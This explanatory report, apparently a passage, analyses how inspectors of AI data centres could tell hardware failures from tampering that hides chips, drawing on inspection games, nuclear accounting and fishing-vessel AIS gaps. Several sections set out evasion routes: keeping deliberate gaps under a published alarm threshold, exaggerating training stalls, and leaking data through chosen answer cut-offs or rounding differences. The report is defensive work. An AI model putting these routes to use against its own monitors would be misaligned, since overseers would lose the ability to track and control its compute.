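Tampering might also affect a group of servers at once, for example if the operator disconnects part of a hall. A scan test checks for too many gaps close together in place and time. If each network switch at the site connects 50 servers, there are 250 groups, and each should average 0.115 gaps a day. If gaps are independent, some group will have three or more in one day about 1.7 times a month, but four or more only about once in 20 months, so four is a reasonable threshold.

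Fixed groups and calendar days can split a cluster in two, so a better version slides the window across the site and through time. To see how large a cluster chance would produce, the inspector can shuffle the times of the month's gaps among the servers that had them, repeat this thousands of times, and record the largest cluster in each shuffle. If the inspector raises an alarm only when the real cluster is larger than 99 per cent of these, the false alarm rate is about 1 per cent. Each server keeps its own number of gaps in every shuffle, so a lemon server doesn't distort the comparison.

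But honest failures also cluster. Clark and colleagues analysed GPUs that fell off the bus on the Titan supercomputer and found that GPUs in the bottom third of a cabinet typically lasted about 1.9 times as long as those in the hotter top third. Failures were also correlated between nearby cabinets and between cabinets with close network connections, possibly because the scheduler gives connected cabinets the same jobs. The data favoured a model with both physical position and network connections over one with physical position alone by about 170,000 to 1.

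The inspector should therefore shuffle gaps only among servers in similar positions, then look for a component that the affected servers share. If only the six newest servers behind a switch stop attesting and the other 44 continue, the switch is unlikely to be the cause.

### From a flag to a probability

Once a test has flagged a gap, Bayes' rule gives the probability of tampering:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

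Suppose one gap is deliberate for every 1,000 that are innocent, and the flagged pattern is 100 times more likely under tampering than under a fault. The odds that a flagged gap is deliberate are then 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. The flag is strong evidence, but the gap is still probably innocent. The inspector could justify a visit or a request for records, but could hardly justify an accusation.

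The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how honest failures are modelled. If a cheating operator would add 100 gaps a month, then under the Poisson model the month with 980 gaps is about 1,800 times more probable with cheating than without it. With 20 per cent variation in the honest rate, it is only about 1.4 times more probable. If the prior odds of cheating in any month are 1 to 1,000, the first model gives a 64 per cent chance of cheating and the second gives 0.14 per cent. An inspector who had never checked for overdispersion could seriously overestimate the chance of cheating.

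### Features that change the likelihood ratio

A count says nothing about the circumstances of each gap, which may be better evidence.

| Feature | Points towards tampering | Points towards a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings | None, for a kind of fault that usually gives them | Errors that the inspector received as they accumulated |
| Length | Much longer than the stated repair needs | Typical of a reset, reboot or repair |
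| Location | Affected servers share no component that could have failed | All servers on one switch or power circuit stop together |
| Workload | Gaps mostly on servers outside the declared jobs | Gaps follow a demanding job or a software update |
| Timing | Chips return when inspectors announce a visit | No relation to visits |
| Broken part | The operator cannot produce the part it says failed | The supplier confirms the fault and the serial number |

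The length of a gap in attestations rarely settles whether someone tampered with the chip. A ten-minute gap lowers the likelihood ratio for tampering because it leaves little time to move the chip, but a gap of several days may only mean the operator was waiting for a spare part.

A single workload can cause many disturbances without any tampering. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that restarted 35 times after a server failure, and the restarts pushed lower-priority jobs off their servers 548 times. If the inspector receives workload attestations, this could look like hundreds of separate disturbances. The job's identity would connect them, so the inspector should ask which job each server was running before treating them as independent.

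Timing evidence is strongest if the operator can't predict inspections. Suppose inspectors make one visit a month on a random date and announce it a day ahead. About one in 30 gaps with innocent causes would end on the day of the announcement by coincidence. If half of the gaps that conceal missing chips ended that day, because the operator had rushed the chips back, the likelihood ratio would be 15. Inspectors would also need to rule out the possibility that staff had hurried to finish repairs before the visit.

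A broken part is good evidence of a fault, but many genuine failures don't leave one. At the IBM failure rates that *ReviveMoE* cites, this site would have between 250 and 625 hardware failures a month, fewer than its 862 expected gaps, and only some of those failures would need the vendor.

Replaced parts may be more useful for checking a site's total number of attestation gaps. RSC-1 had 2.8 times the failure rate of its twin, RSC-2, and Meta replaced GPUs in RSC-1 about three times as often, which is good evidence that the extra failures were real. If an operator's gaps doubled while its replacements stayed level, the inspector would want to know why, although a software fault could explain the difference.

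### How reliable are early warnings?

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, tested how often warning signs precede GPU faults. They used telemetry (routine readings such as temperature, power and error counts) from a cluster belonging to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Their system, Falcon, compares each GPU's readings with its own recent readings and with those of other GPUs on the same server doing the same task. It has a separate model for each type of fault and issues a warning only after several high risk scores.

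Using data from 313 GPUs, the team trained Falcon on earlier data and tested it on later data. A warning counted as correct if a repair ticket for that fault followed within 48 hours. The published percentages imply the following counts. The last column shows how much a missing warning would raise the odds of tampering, assuming a healthy chip never produces a warning.

| Fault | Faults with a warning | Warnings that were correct | Median notice | Effect of no warning on the odds |
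|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to replace bad memory rows | 11 of 26 (42%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 22 hours | × 1.7 |
| Unknown power error | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 32 (22%) | 36 hours | × 3.3 |
| High temperature | 12 of 15 (80%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 23 hours | × 5 |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 17 hours | × 1.5 |

The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − the share of faults with a warning). Even for overheating, the most predictable fault, a missing warning multiplies the odds of tampering by only five. The percentages are also based on small numbers of faults, so the true values could be quite different.

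A missing warning is even weaker evidence of tampering when the gap is unexplained. Only 41 per cent of the cluster's repair tickets were for hardware faults; 46 per cent were for software and 13 per cent for the building or its surroundings. Falcon warned of 32 of the 57 faults in the test, or 56 per cent. If it warned of the same share of all hardware faults and of no software or building faults, about 23 per cent of honest failures would come with a warning, and a missing warning would multiply the odds of tampering by just 1.3. Sun and colleagues chose faults that seemed likely to give signs in advance, so the true multiplier is probably closer to 1. Some readings were also missing for days at a time, so a warning may be absent only because the data were missing.

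A warning that did occur could be much better evidence. ByteDance ran a stricter version of the system for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs, looking only for failures to replace bad memory rows. Engineers confirmed 40 of its 50 alerts. ByteDance keeps the total number of such failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed.

If those GPUs were in servers of eight, about 0.27 per cent of servers would have had an alert in any two-day period. If we also assume that the system gave an alert before 10 per cent of honest gaps, an alert before a gap would be about 37 times as likely if the cause was a fault as it would be if someone had tampered with a randomly chosen server.

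A dishonest operator would not choose chips at random, though. At ByteDance's rate, the site of 100,000 chips would have about 500 alerts a month, and engineers would fail to confirm about 100 of them. The operator sees the alerts first, so it could secretly use those 100 apparently healthy servers and blame the missing attestations on the predicted faults. An inspector should therefore give an alert much less weight unless someone independent has examined the chip.

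### Combining the evidence

If two features are independent under both explanations, the inspector can multiply their likelihood ratios. For the flagged gap with odds of 1 to 10, a missing warning (× 1.3) and a return on the day of an announced visit (× 15) would bring the odds to almost 2 to 1, or a 66 per cent chance of tampering. If instead the supplier confirmed a broken part, and this were 50 times more likely after a fault than after tampering, the chance would fall from 9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. These ratios are assumptions, except for the 1.3, which rests partly on ByteDance's data.

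When features are related, the inspector should estimate how probable they are together instead of multiplying their ratios. For example, a long gap and a broken part may both result from the same repair, so multiplying their ratios would count the repair twice.

### Operators who know the test

So far we have treated the operator's behavior as random, but a real operator will try to defeat the test. The branch of game theory that studies this problem is called inspection games. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector who wants to deter illegal activity and, if that fails, to detect it as soon and with as high a probability as possible. The other side can manipulate the data that the inspector sees.

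Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, work out how much detection deterrence needs. Suppose an operator gains 1 from undetected cheating, loses b if caught, and loses h from a false alarm while honest. If the false alarm rate is a, cheating and honesty are equally attractive when the detection probability is:

(1 + h × a) ÷ (1 + b)

If an operator would lose nine times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, and there are no false alarms, a detection probability of 10 per cent is enough to deter it. False alarms weaken deterrence by making honesty less rewarding. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and a loss of twice the potential gain for each false alarm, the required detection probability rises to 11 per cent. A weak statistical test may therefore still deter an operator with a lot to lose, though a state that expects a decisive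 advantage from secret computing may weigh the gains and losses very differently.

Publishing the test could help the inspector deter violations, because an operator who knows that an alarm will certainly follow a violation has a clear reason to comply. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a chapter in a handbook of game theory, treats announcing a strategy and committing to it as a form of leadership that naturally suits inspectors.

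However, an operator who knows the published threshold on the number of gaps can watch honest failures accumulate, add deliberate gaps only when there is room below the threshold, and stop if there are too many honest failures that month. Detection probabilities calculated for a fixed number of added gaps don't apply to an operator who can adjust the number. Avenhaus and Zamir analyse a similar option, in which the operator sees the first period's result and can abandon the rest of the plan.

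### Lessons from nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem because they can't measure material exactly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes their methods in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). At a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk, inspectors compare the recorded amount with the measured amount. The difference, called material unaccounted for (MUF), is rarely zero even when nobody has taken any material, because every measurement has some error.

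An operator can remove nuclear material, leave the shortfall in the accounts and hope it passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). A chip operator who admits every gap but blames them all on hardware would be doing much the same.

The loss of a given amount of plutonium is harder to detect at a larger plant. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1 per cent when inspectors balance the accounts. At a plant handling 800 kilograms, that is 8 kilograms, the amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear weapon. A large chip site has the same problem, since its ordinary failures can outnumber the missing attestations an operator needs to hide tampering.

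The IAEA sets targets for the probability of detecting a given diversion within a given time. It can also set limits of three standard deviations around the material unaccounted for (MUF), which would fall outside them by chance only 0.27 per cent of the time. At the hypothetical site, the upper limit would be about 950 gaps under the Poisson model and about 1,390 with 20 per cent variation, so 980 gaps would exceed the Poisson limit but fall well below the other.

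An inspector can also use such targets to calculate the smallest violation the test would reliably catch. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection target of 90 per cent, that is about 110 added gaps in a month under the Poisson model, or about 670 with 20 per cent variation. These figures assume that the operator does not adjust the number during the month.

A patient operator would spread the violation over many months. Avenhaus and Zamir show that if the time of detection doesn't matter and measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the inspector should ignore interim results and test the total for the whole period. The operator's best plan is to divert more in periods with larger errors, and equal amounts in periods that are equally uncertain.

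Suppose the chip operator adds 20 gaps a month for a year, 240 in all. Twelve monthly tests, each with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, would detect the violation 46 per cent of the time. If the operator added no gaps, they would have an 11 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm over the year. A single test of the year's total, with the same 11 per cent false alarm rate, would detect the violation 87 per cent of the time. These calculations use the Poisson model.

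A serious disadvantage of the yearly test for chips is that the inspector has to estimate the honest failure rate, whereas nuclear inspectors can check measurement errors against known standards. If that estimate is 2 per cent too low, the site will appear to have about 207 extra gaps in a year, nearly as many as the operator added. Waiting a year may also be unacceptable if a secret training run would finish in three months. When Avenhaus and Zamir assume that early detection is valuable, their inspector sometimes raises an alarm after the first period.

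Random physical checks are harder to evade than any threshold. The IAEA uses this formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, D is the number that are false, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose 20 of the month's 980 gaps are deliberate, and the inspector accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing all 20. The inspector would then need to investigate 107 randomly chosen gaps. If 118 were deliberate, investigating 19 would be enough. The variation in the honest failure rate doesn't affect these sample sizes. An operator who knows the formula still can't tell which gaps the inspector will choose.

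The formula assumes that an investigation always establishes whether a gap was deliberate. That would often be true for a dead chip with a serial number and a repair record, but a server that went silent for 20 minutes and recovered after a reboot may leave nothing to examine. If the inspector recognised only half of the deliberate gaps investigated, they would have to check about 205 gaps instead of 107 for the same 90 per cent chance of finding at least one deliberate gap.

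## The same site: how much computing could be hidden among ordinary failures

An inspector can't tell from an alarm that counts gaps how much a missed violation would matter. Rules on AI are often based on amounts of computing, and a few hundred unseen chips are a serious problem only if they could do something significant, such as train a powerful model. The inspector can calculate an upper bound on the hidden computing at the 100,000-chip site by assuming that every chip the operator reports as under repair is secretly working at full speed. The true figure must be lower, because many of those chips are broken.

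### Chips out for repair

The average number of chips out of service is the number that stop each day multiplied by the days each one is away. At Meta's 2026 rate, the site has about 29 interruptions a day, and hardware causes 78 per cent of them. In their simulations, Arfeen and colleagues assumed that recovery from a hardware failure takes three or five days, and warned that this might be too short for parts in high demand. Suppose that each hardware failure removes a whole server of eight chips for four days:

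28.75 failures × 0.78 × 8 chips × 4 days ≈ 718 chips

That is 0.7 per cent of the site. Software failures would add only about six chips, because recovering from them takes three hours, according to Arfeen and colleagues.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the peak speed of an H100 as about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations (additions or multiplications) a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent of the peak, a typical figure for large training runs, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴. In a year, the 718 chips could therefore perform:

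718 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁴ operations

If the site instead has a failure every 18 minutes, as Salpekar and colleagues estimate for 100,000 GPUs, about 2,000 chips are out of service at any time and the bound rises to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year.

The table shows how long each group of chips would need to match some well-known training runs and legal thresholds.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | 718 chips | 2,000 chips |
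|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in a proposed treaty | 10²⁴ | 40 days | 14 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 7 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without its final training stages | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 13 months | 5 months |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 years | 10 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 11 years | 4 years |
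| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 55 years | 20 years |

The figures for GPT-4 and Llama come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models. Epoch AI also lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Rahman gives the figures for DeepSeek-V3, the California law and the treaty. The treaty is a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues to ban larger training runs.

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk but does not ban it. The European Commission can change this threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

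Both bounds are far below the largest known run, but the comparison with Grok 4 may understate the risk because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained V4-Pro, a strong 2026 model, on more than 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using 49 billion of its parameters for each token. A standard rule estimates training operations as six times parameters times tokens, which gives 9.4 × 10²⁴. The smaller bound is therefore enough to repeat most of that training in about a year.

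The bound also depends heavily on its inputs:

- If only the faulty chip stops attesting and the other seven in its server continue, about 90 chips are silent and the bound falls to 1.1 × 10²⁴.
- If repairs take two weeks, about 2,500 chips are out and it rises to 3.2 × 10²⁵.
- If the site has Blackwell GPUs, which NVIDIA's service can attest and which Rahman's figures make about 2.3 times as fast as H100s, it rises to 2.1 × 10²⁵.
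- If the secret job uses 8-bit arithmetic, the peak speed of an H100 doubles, and the bound could double too.

The amount of computing that could be hidden depends most on the size of the site. Epoch AI (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The same 0.7 per cent of that site could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year, which is above the California threshold.

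### The excess that would escape an alarm

A site that really has 29 interruptions a day can't use all 718 chips, because genuine faults account for most of the missing servers. The operator could still add deliberate gaps to the genuine ones. The number it could add depends on the inspector's alarm threshold, set here at three standard deviations above the expected 862 gaps a month.

If the inspector knows the honest failure rate exactly, three standard deviations are 88 gaps. With eight chips silent for four days each time, that is:

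88 gaps × 8 chips × 4 days ÷ 30 days ≈ 94 chips

These chips could perform 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations a year. If the rate of ordinary failures varies by 20 per cent from month to month, three standard deviations is 525 gaps. That many gaps could hide 560 chips, which could perform 7 × 10²⁴ operations a year. Uncertainty about the baseline therefore makes the violation that could go undetected six times as large.

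The difference grows with the size of the site. Random noise in the count increases with the square root of the number of failures, while an error in the baseline increases in direct proportion to that number. The two are equal at about 25 gaps a month, the number expected at a site with 2,900 chips and this failure rate. On any larger site, uncertainty about the baseline matters more.

Waiting for more data reduces the noise but may not correct the baseline. The next table shows how many chips could stay hidden on average if the inspector tested one month's total or a year's.

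| What the inspector knows about the honest rate | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rate | 94 chips | 27 chips |
| Rate varies by 20%, independently each month | 560 chips | 160 chips |
| Estimate may be wrong by 20% all year | 560 chips | 550 chips |

The last case is the most worrying, and it could easily happen if the operator inflated the failure rate while the inspector was measuring it. Even a variation of 20 per cent may be optimistic. About 50 per cent would fit Meta's RSC-1 cluster better, and at that level 1,380 chips could escape a monthly alarm. An inspector who expected a failure every 18 minutes at a site that really had one every 50 minutes would overlook about 1,280 chips.

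An inspector with limited time should therefore work on the baseline before refining the statistical test. Reducing the baseline's uncertainty from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would cut the number of chips that could go undetected from 560 to about 170.

The alarm also counts gaps without considering their length. If the 88 extra gaps lasted two weeks each instead of four days, they would cover about 330 chips without changing the count. The inspector should also add up the chip-days missing each month and test that total against the repair times of comparable sites.

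### Silent, stalled and removed chips

An operator could hide computing in chips that stop attesting, in chips that attest normally but whose work the operator says has been stalled by a failure elsewhere, or in chips declared dead and removed from the site. The inspector needs a separate bound on how much computing could be hidden in each group, because each leaves different evidence.

| Pool | What the inspector sees | Chips at the 100,000-chip site | Bound on operations a year |
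|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Missing attestations | 718 to 2,000 at any time | 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Stalled | Normal attestations, slow progress on the declared job | Equivalent of 3,000 to 56,000 working all the time | 4 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ |
| Removed | A record that ends for good | 400 to 8,000 more each year | Grows every year |

**Stalled chips.** Healthy chips that wait while a training run recovers from a failure still answer challenges, so their records look perfect under presence attestation. If the site lost only 3 per cent of its time, the lower end of what Salpekar and colleagues measured on 32,000 GPUs, the loss would equal 3,000 chips sitting idle all year. At the 56 per cent they estimate for 100,000 GPUs with the old recovery method, it would equal 56,000 idle chips. If those 56,000 were secretly working, they could exceed the computing used for Grok 4 within nine months.

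This bound is much looser than the one for silent chips. Real stalls last minutes, and the chips spend some of that time restarting the declared run. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections between 98,000 GPUs took about 200 seconds, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. A second job would have little time to start, do useful work and save its results before the declared run resumed.

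The greater risk is that an operator exaggerates the stalls. If a run really makes progress 80 per cent of the time but the operator declares 44 per cent, computing time equivalent to 36,000 chips is unaccounted for, and the operator could use it in periods of any length. Every attestation would still arrive on time, so an alarm based on gaps would never go off. To find the discrepancy, the inspector would have to compare the training actually completed with the amount the chips should have completed, or receive workload attestations.

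Spare chips also belong in this pool. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that a job on 32,000 GPUs working in groups of 64 would need about 2,500 spares to stay at full size through every failure. Those spares would do no useful work most of the time. At that ratio, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 7,600 spares that attest normally, roughly ten times the smaller estimate for silent chips.

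**Removed chips.** Chips that the operator declares dead never come back, so the number removed keeps rising. The number silent during repairs stays roughly level because those servers return after a few days. A site of 100,000 chips would lose 400 to 800 a year at the replacement rates of the Delta supercomputer, or about 8,000 at the rate of the older Titan.

The total computing these chips could do grows faster than their number, because those removed first have had the longest time to work. Suppose the operator steadily removes 800 chips a year and every one of them secretly works somewhere else. They could perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the first year and 4.5 × 10²⁵ over the first three years, more than training Llama 3.1-405B took. Dead chips would contribute nothing, so the inspector mainly needs to find out how many of the removed chips are really dead.

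An inspector can't detect 800 chip removals a year from a monthly count of gaps. They amount to only about 67 a month, compared with 862 gaps of all kinds, and each one looks at first like an ordinary failure. The inspector should count permanent gaps separately and keep a running list of the serial numbers that have disappeared.

Rahman recommends a registry in which chip owners must report possession, transfer and decommissioning. This would supply the list, but an owner could report a working chip as decommissioned, so someone would still have to see the chip or witness its destruction. Rahman also expects that a large number of chips going dark would alert the authorities. That is probably true if they disappear suddenly, but a steady loss at the normal replacement rate would stand out less.

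### Practical limits on scattered chips

The bounds assume that an operator could use every missing chip as efficiently as the chips in a declared training run. Several things would prevent this, and some of them also give the inspector more to check.

**Power.** The 718 silent chips fill about 90 servers. If a busy server uses 8 kilowatts, as in the earlier example, together they would draw about 0.7 of the site's 100 megawatts. A meter on the main supply would be unlikely to reveal this, since the site's normal consumption probably varies by more. Meters on individual racks would be far more useful, because a server that is supposedly switched off for repair should draw nothing.

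Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, but chips hidden among ordinary failures would be scattered across the site. At Meta, the delay between GPUs in different racks of the same zone is 7 times the delay within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The group of hidden chips would also keep changing, since about 22 servers would leave for repair and another 22 would return every day.

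Training is still possible over slow connections. Rahman modelled training on small groups of chips linked by ordinary internet connections, where each group works on its own copy of the model and the groups combine their results only occasionally. The copies diverge between these updates, which wastes some of the work. Training was 37 per cent as efficient as in a single cluster with 34 groups of 16 chips, and 26 per cent as efficient with 101 groups. If the 90 silent servers suffered a similar loss, their 9 × 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to 2.3 to 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a single cluster. The loss might be smaller because a data centre's own network is faster than the internet.

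These efficiencies are uncertain because Rahman extrapolated them from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The largest published run using the method, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the smaller bound. Networking also matters much less for running a finished model than for training one, since each server can often work alone. An inspector worried about secret use of existing models should therefore not reduce the bound because of networking.

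To hide 718 chips through invented hardware failures alone, an operator would have to invent about 8,200 failures a year. Each would need plausible error logs, and many would need a repair ticket, so technicians would notice that no repairs were taking place. Even the 88 extra gaps a month that might not trigger the alarm would require more than 1,000 false reports a year. Rahman counts whistleblower programmes among the most effective countermeasures and notes that the chance of detection grows the longer an operation runs. The silent chips would need 13 months to reach the EU threshold, which would give many staff time to report the scheme.

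Chips moved to a second site would need a building with electricity, cooling and a network connection. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and 718 chips kept together would be about 45 times that limit. Dividing them among many small sites would make them less efficient and involve more people. But Rahman concludes that sites below the limit would be undetectable from their heat or power use, so the inspector is more likely to notice that chips have left the declared site than to find them afterwards.

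### Failures as a way to send messages

An operator who computes in secret inside a monitored data centre also has to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every network link between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway records a hash of all the data that passes, so the inspector can later demand the original data and check whether the declared work produced it. It also evens out the timing of the traffic and overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages.

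The operator could still use failures to send information past the gateway. Suppose the data centre answers questions from the public, and an answer stops partway through. The operator says a chip failed. If the operator chose where the answer stopped, someone outside could read a message from the stopping point.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much this channel could carry at a site with 200,000 GPUs. From the Llama 3 run they take a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, which gives 96 failures a day. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens has about 8,000 possible stopping points, and choosing one of them conveys log₂(8,000), or about 13 bits:

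96 failures × 13 bits ≈ 1,250 bits a day

That is about one kilobit, or roughly 150 characters of text. A one-terabyte model would need more than 17 million years to leave the data centre this way, but a kilobit is enough for a password or the answer to a yes-or-no question. The channel therefore matters mainly if the operator can also compute in secret and needs to send out only a short result. For this reason, Cankaya and colleagues want other checks on how the chips are used, such as taps on the network inside the data centre.

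The estimate assumes that the whole site is answering questions at full capacity and that the operator controls every failure. It also uses a failure rate from training, because Cankaya and colleagues found no published rate for chips that answer questions. At Meta's 2026 rate, the same calculation gives about 750 bits a day, and at one failure every 18 minutes per 100,000 chips it gives about 2,100. The operator could convey more than the estimate by also choosing which answer to interrupt, since the calculation counts only where an answer stops.

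Other channels could carry much more data than faked failures. Rounding in the hardware makes AI models produce slightly different outputs from the same input, and an operator could hide data in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry up to 40 megabits a second at the same site, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An inspector should deal with it well before worrying about faked failures.

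They suggest two remedies for the failure channel. The inspector could search the traffic that the gateway has already hashed for suspicious failure rates, although this would need a reliable baseline, just as the count of gaps does. If even a kilobit a day were too much, the gateway could interrupt some answers itself, in a way that nobody outside could tell from a real failure. These interruptions would garble any message but annoy some customers. The gateway would also have to record the failures it caused, or the inspector might blame the operator for them.

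## Fishing vessels that stop broadcasting their position

Maritime authorities already face the problem that an inspector of AI chips would have. When a ship stops broadcasting its position, they have to decide whether to investigate, even though the crew may have done nothing wrong.

In the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder broadcasts a ship's identity, position, speed and direction so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites and receivers on land also pick up the broadcasts. According to *Data Caveats*, a page from Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks fishing, a single vessel commonly leaves hundreds or thousands of recorded positions a day.

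Whether a fishing vessel must broadcast its position depends on its size and where it is registered. The main international convention on safety at sea requires AIS on ships, but its standards do not cover fishing vessels, as *Estimating Speed Error of Commercial Radar Tracking* notes. The European Union requires AIS on its own fishing vessels over 15 metres long. Many governments also require a separate vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports to a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered. A ship that has vanished from AIS may still be visible to its flag state, but governments rarely share VMS data.

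### Innocent and lawful silences

Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) give three basic causes of AIS gaps in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*: too many vessels in one place, poor equipment on the vessel or at the receiver, and deliberate disabling. In crowded waters, transmissions overlap and satellites cannot separate them. The number of satellites overhead also changes from hour to hour. Receivers on land generally reach no further than about 50 nautical miles, so a ship that leaves their range and enters an area with poor satellite reception seems to disappear. Some crews switch the transponder off in port, which probably explains many gaps that last for months.

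Even switching off AIS deliberately can be lawful. Ships often do it in dangerous waters because pirates use AIS to find targets, and fishing crews do it to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. An investigator therefore has to establish both whether the crew caused the gap and whether the gap concealed a violation.

### Sorting deliberate gaps from technical ones

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to identify deliberate silences across the world's fishing fleets. They started with more than 28 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019, including 3.7 billion from fishing vessels. A gap counted as suspected disabling only if it met four conditions:

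- It lasted at least 12 hours.
- It began more than 50 nautical miles from shore.
- It began where satellites could be expected to receive more than 10 positions per vessel per day.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

The first condition excludes gaps caused by having few satellites overhead. The second excludes gaps in crowded coastal waters and gaps from the handover between land receivers and satellites.

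For the third, the team mapped reception quality. They divided the ocean into one-degree squares and calculated the average number of messages that satellites received per vessel per day in each square. They then interpolated these averages to quarter-degree squares. They made separate maps for Class A and Class B transponders.

The fourth condition matters because poor reception can cause long gaps by chance. Suppose a vessel's positions arrive independently at an average of 10 a day. The chance of receiving none in a given 12 hours is e^−5, or 0.7 per cent, so a vessel at sea for 300 days a year would have about four such periods. At an average of 14 positions per 12 hours, the chance falls to e^−14, less than one in a million. Real positions arrive in bursts as satellites pass, so the true chances are higher, but frequent reception just before a gap still makes poor reception a much less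 likely explanation.

The rules flagged 55,368 suspected disabling events, involving 5,269 vessel identities from 101 flag states. More than 40 per cent of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one. The events covered between 3.2 and 6.0 per cent of the vessels' time at sea. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap in broadcasting, and the upper figure, more than 4.9 million hours, counts every gap in full.

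| Vessels | Suspected events | Share of time hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna purse seiners (encircling nets) | 8,620 | 10.7–20.6% |
| Squid jiggers (lights and hooked lines) | 16,021 | 5.0–7.2% |
| Trawlers (towed nets) | 7,913 | 3.5–5.0% |
| Drifting longliners (long baited lines) | 18,641 | 2.0–4.6% |
| Spanish flag | 4,100 | 6.5–13.8% |
| US flag | 3,543 | 4.7–8.3% |
| Taiwanese flag | 12,867 | 3.8–6.3% |
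| Chinese flag | 15,624 | 3.0–5.4% |
| All fishing vessels | 55,368 | 3.2–6.0% |

### Where and why vessels went silent

Four areas accounted for 40 per cent of the hidden hours: the waters next to Argentina's exclusive economic zone (16 per cent), the Northwest Pacific (13), the waters next to West African exclusive economic zones (8) and an area near Alaska (3). An exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast, and the country controls fishing within it.

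Welch and colleagues looked for reasons by comparing places with suspected disabling to places with fishing but no disabling. They used boosted regression trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, with eight features of each place as inputs. The most informative feature was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships waiting at sea, which accounted for 49 per cent of the total importance. These ships collect catches from fishing vessels, a transfer called transshipment, which can be legal but also lets crews mix illegal fish into the supply. More than half of the squid jiggers' broadcasting gaps began or ended close enough to such a ship for a transfer.

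Disabling by longliners peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, where most exclusive economic zones end. Over 96 per cent of the disabling events next to a zone were next to a foreign one. Fishing is common along these borders anyway, so the team compared disabling with the amount of fishing. The waters off Argentina, Russia and Peru each accounted for a larger share of disabling than of fishing.

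Other patterns suggested lawful motives. Trawlers tended to go silent in productive waters, probably to hide good fishing spots from competitors. For tuna purse seiners, the most important predictor of silence was closeness to reported pirate attacks. The silences near Alaska came mainly from US trawlers, which American authorities could still follow through VMS. Welch and colleagues conclude that these crews were probably hiding from other fishing boats. These results are all correlations between places, so they can't establish why a particular crew switched off its transponder.

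### Testing the classification

The team chose and tested the rules using labelled disabling events from exactEarth, another satellite AIS company. In the test, the chosen rules had a precision of 86 per cent, meaning that 86 per cent of the gaps they flagged were labelled deliberate. They also wrongly flagged 3.72 per cent of the innocent gaps.

The published scores also imply how many deliberate gaps the rules missed. Welch and colleagues judged each set of rules by its F0.5 score, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of deliberate gaps that the rules catch, and gives more weight to precision:

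F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

A score of 0.739 and a precision of 0.86 imply a recall of about 47 per cent, so the rules missed about half of the deliberate gaps in the test. Accepting those misses is sensible in a study meant to avoid false accusations, but it means that the 55,368 events are probably an undercount.

The rules are about 13 times as likely to flag a deliberate gap as any other gap (a likelihood ratio of 47 ÷ 3.72). Their precision of 86 per cent depends on about a third of the gaps in the test being deliberate. In waters where one gap in ten is deliberate, the same rules would have a precision of about 59 per cent. That is acceptable for a global dataset but too low for a prosecutor relying on a single flag.

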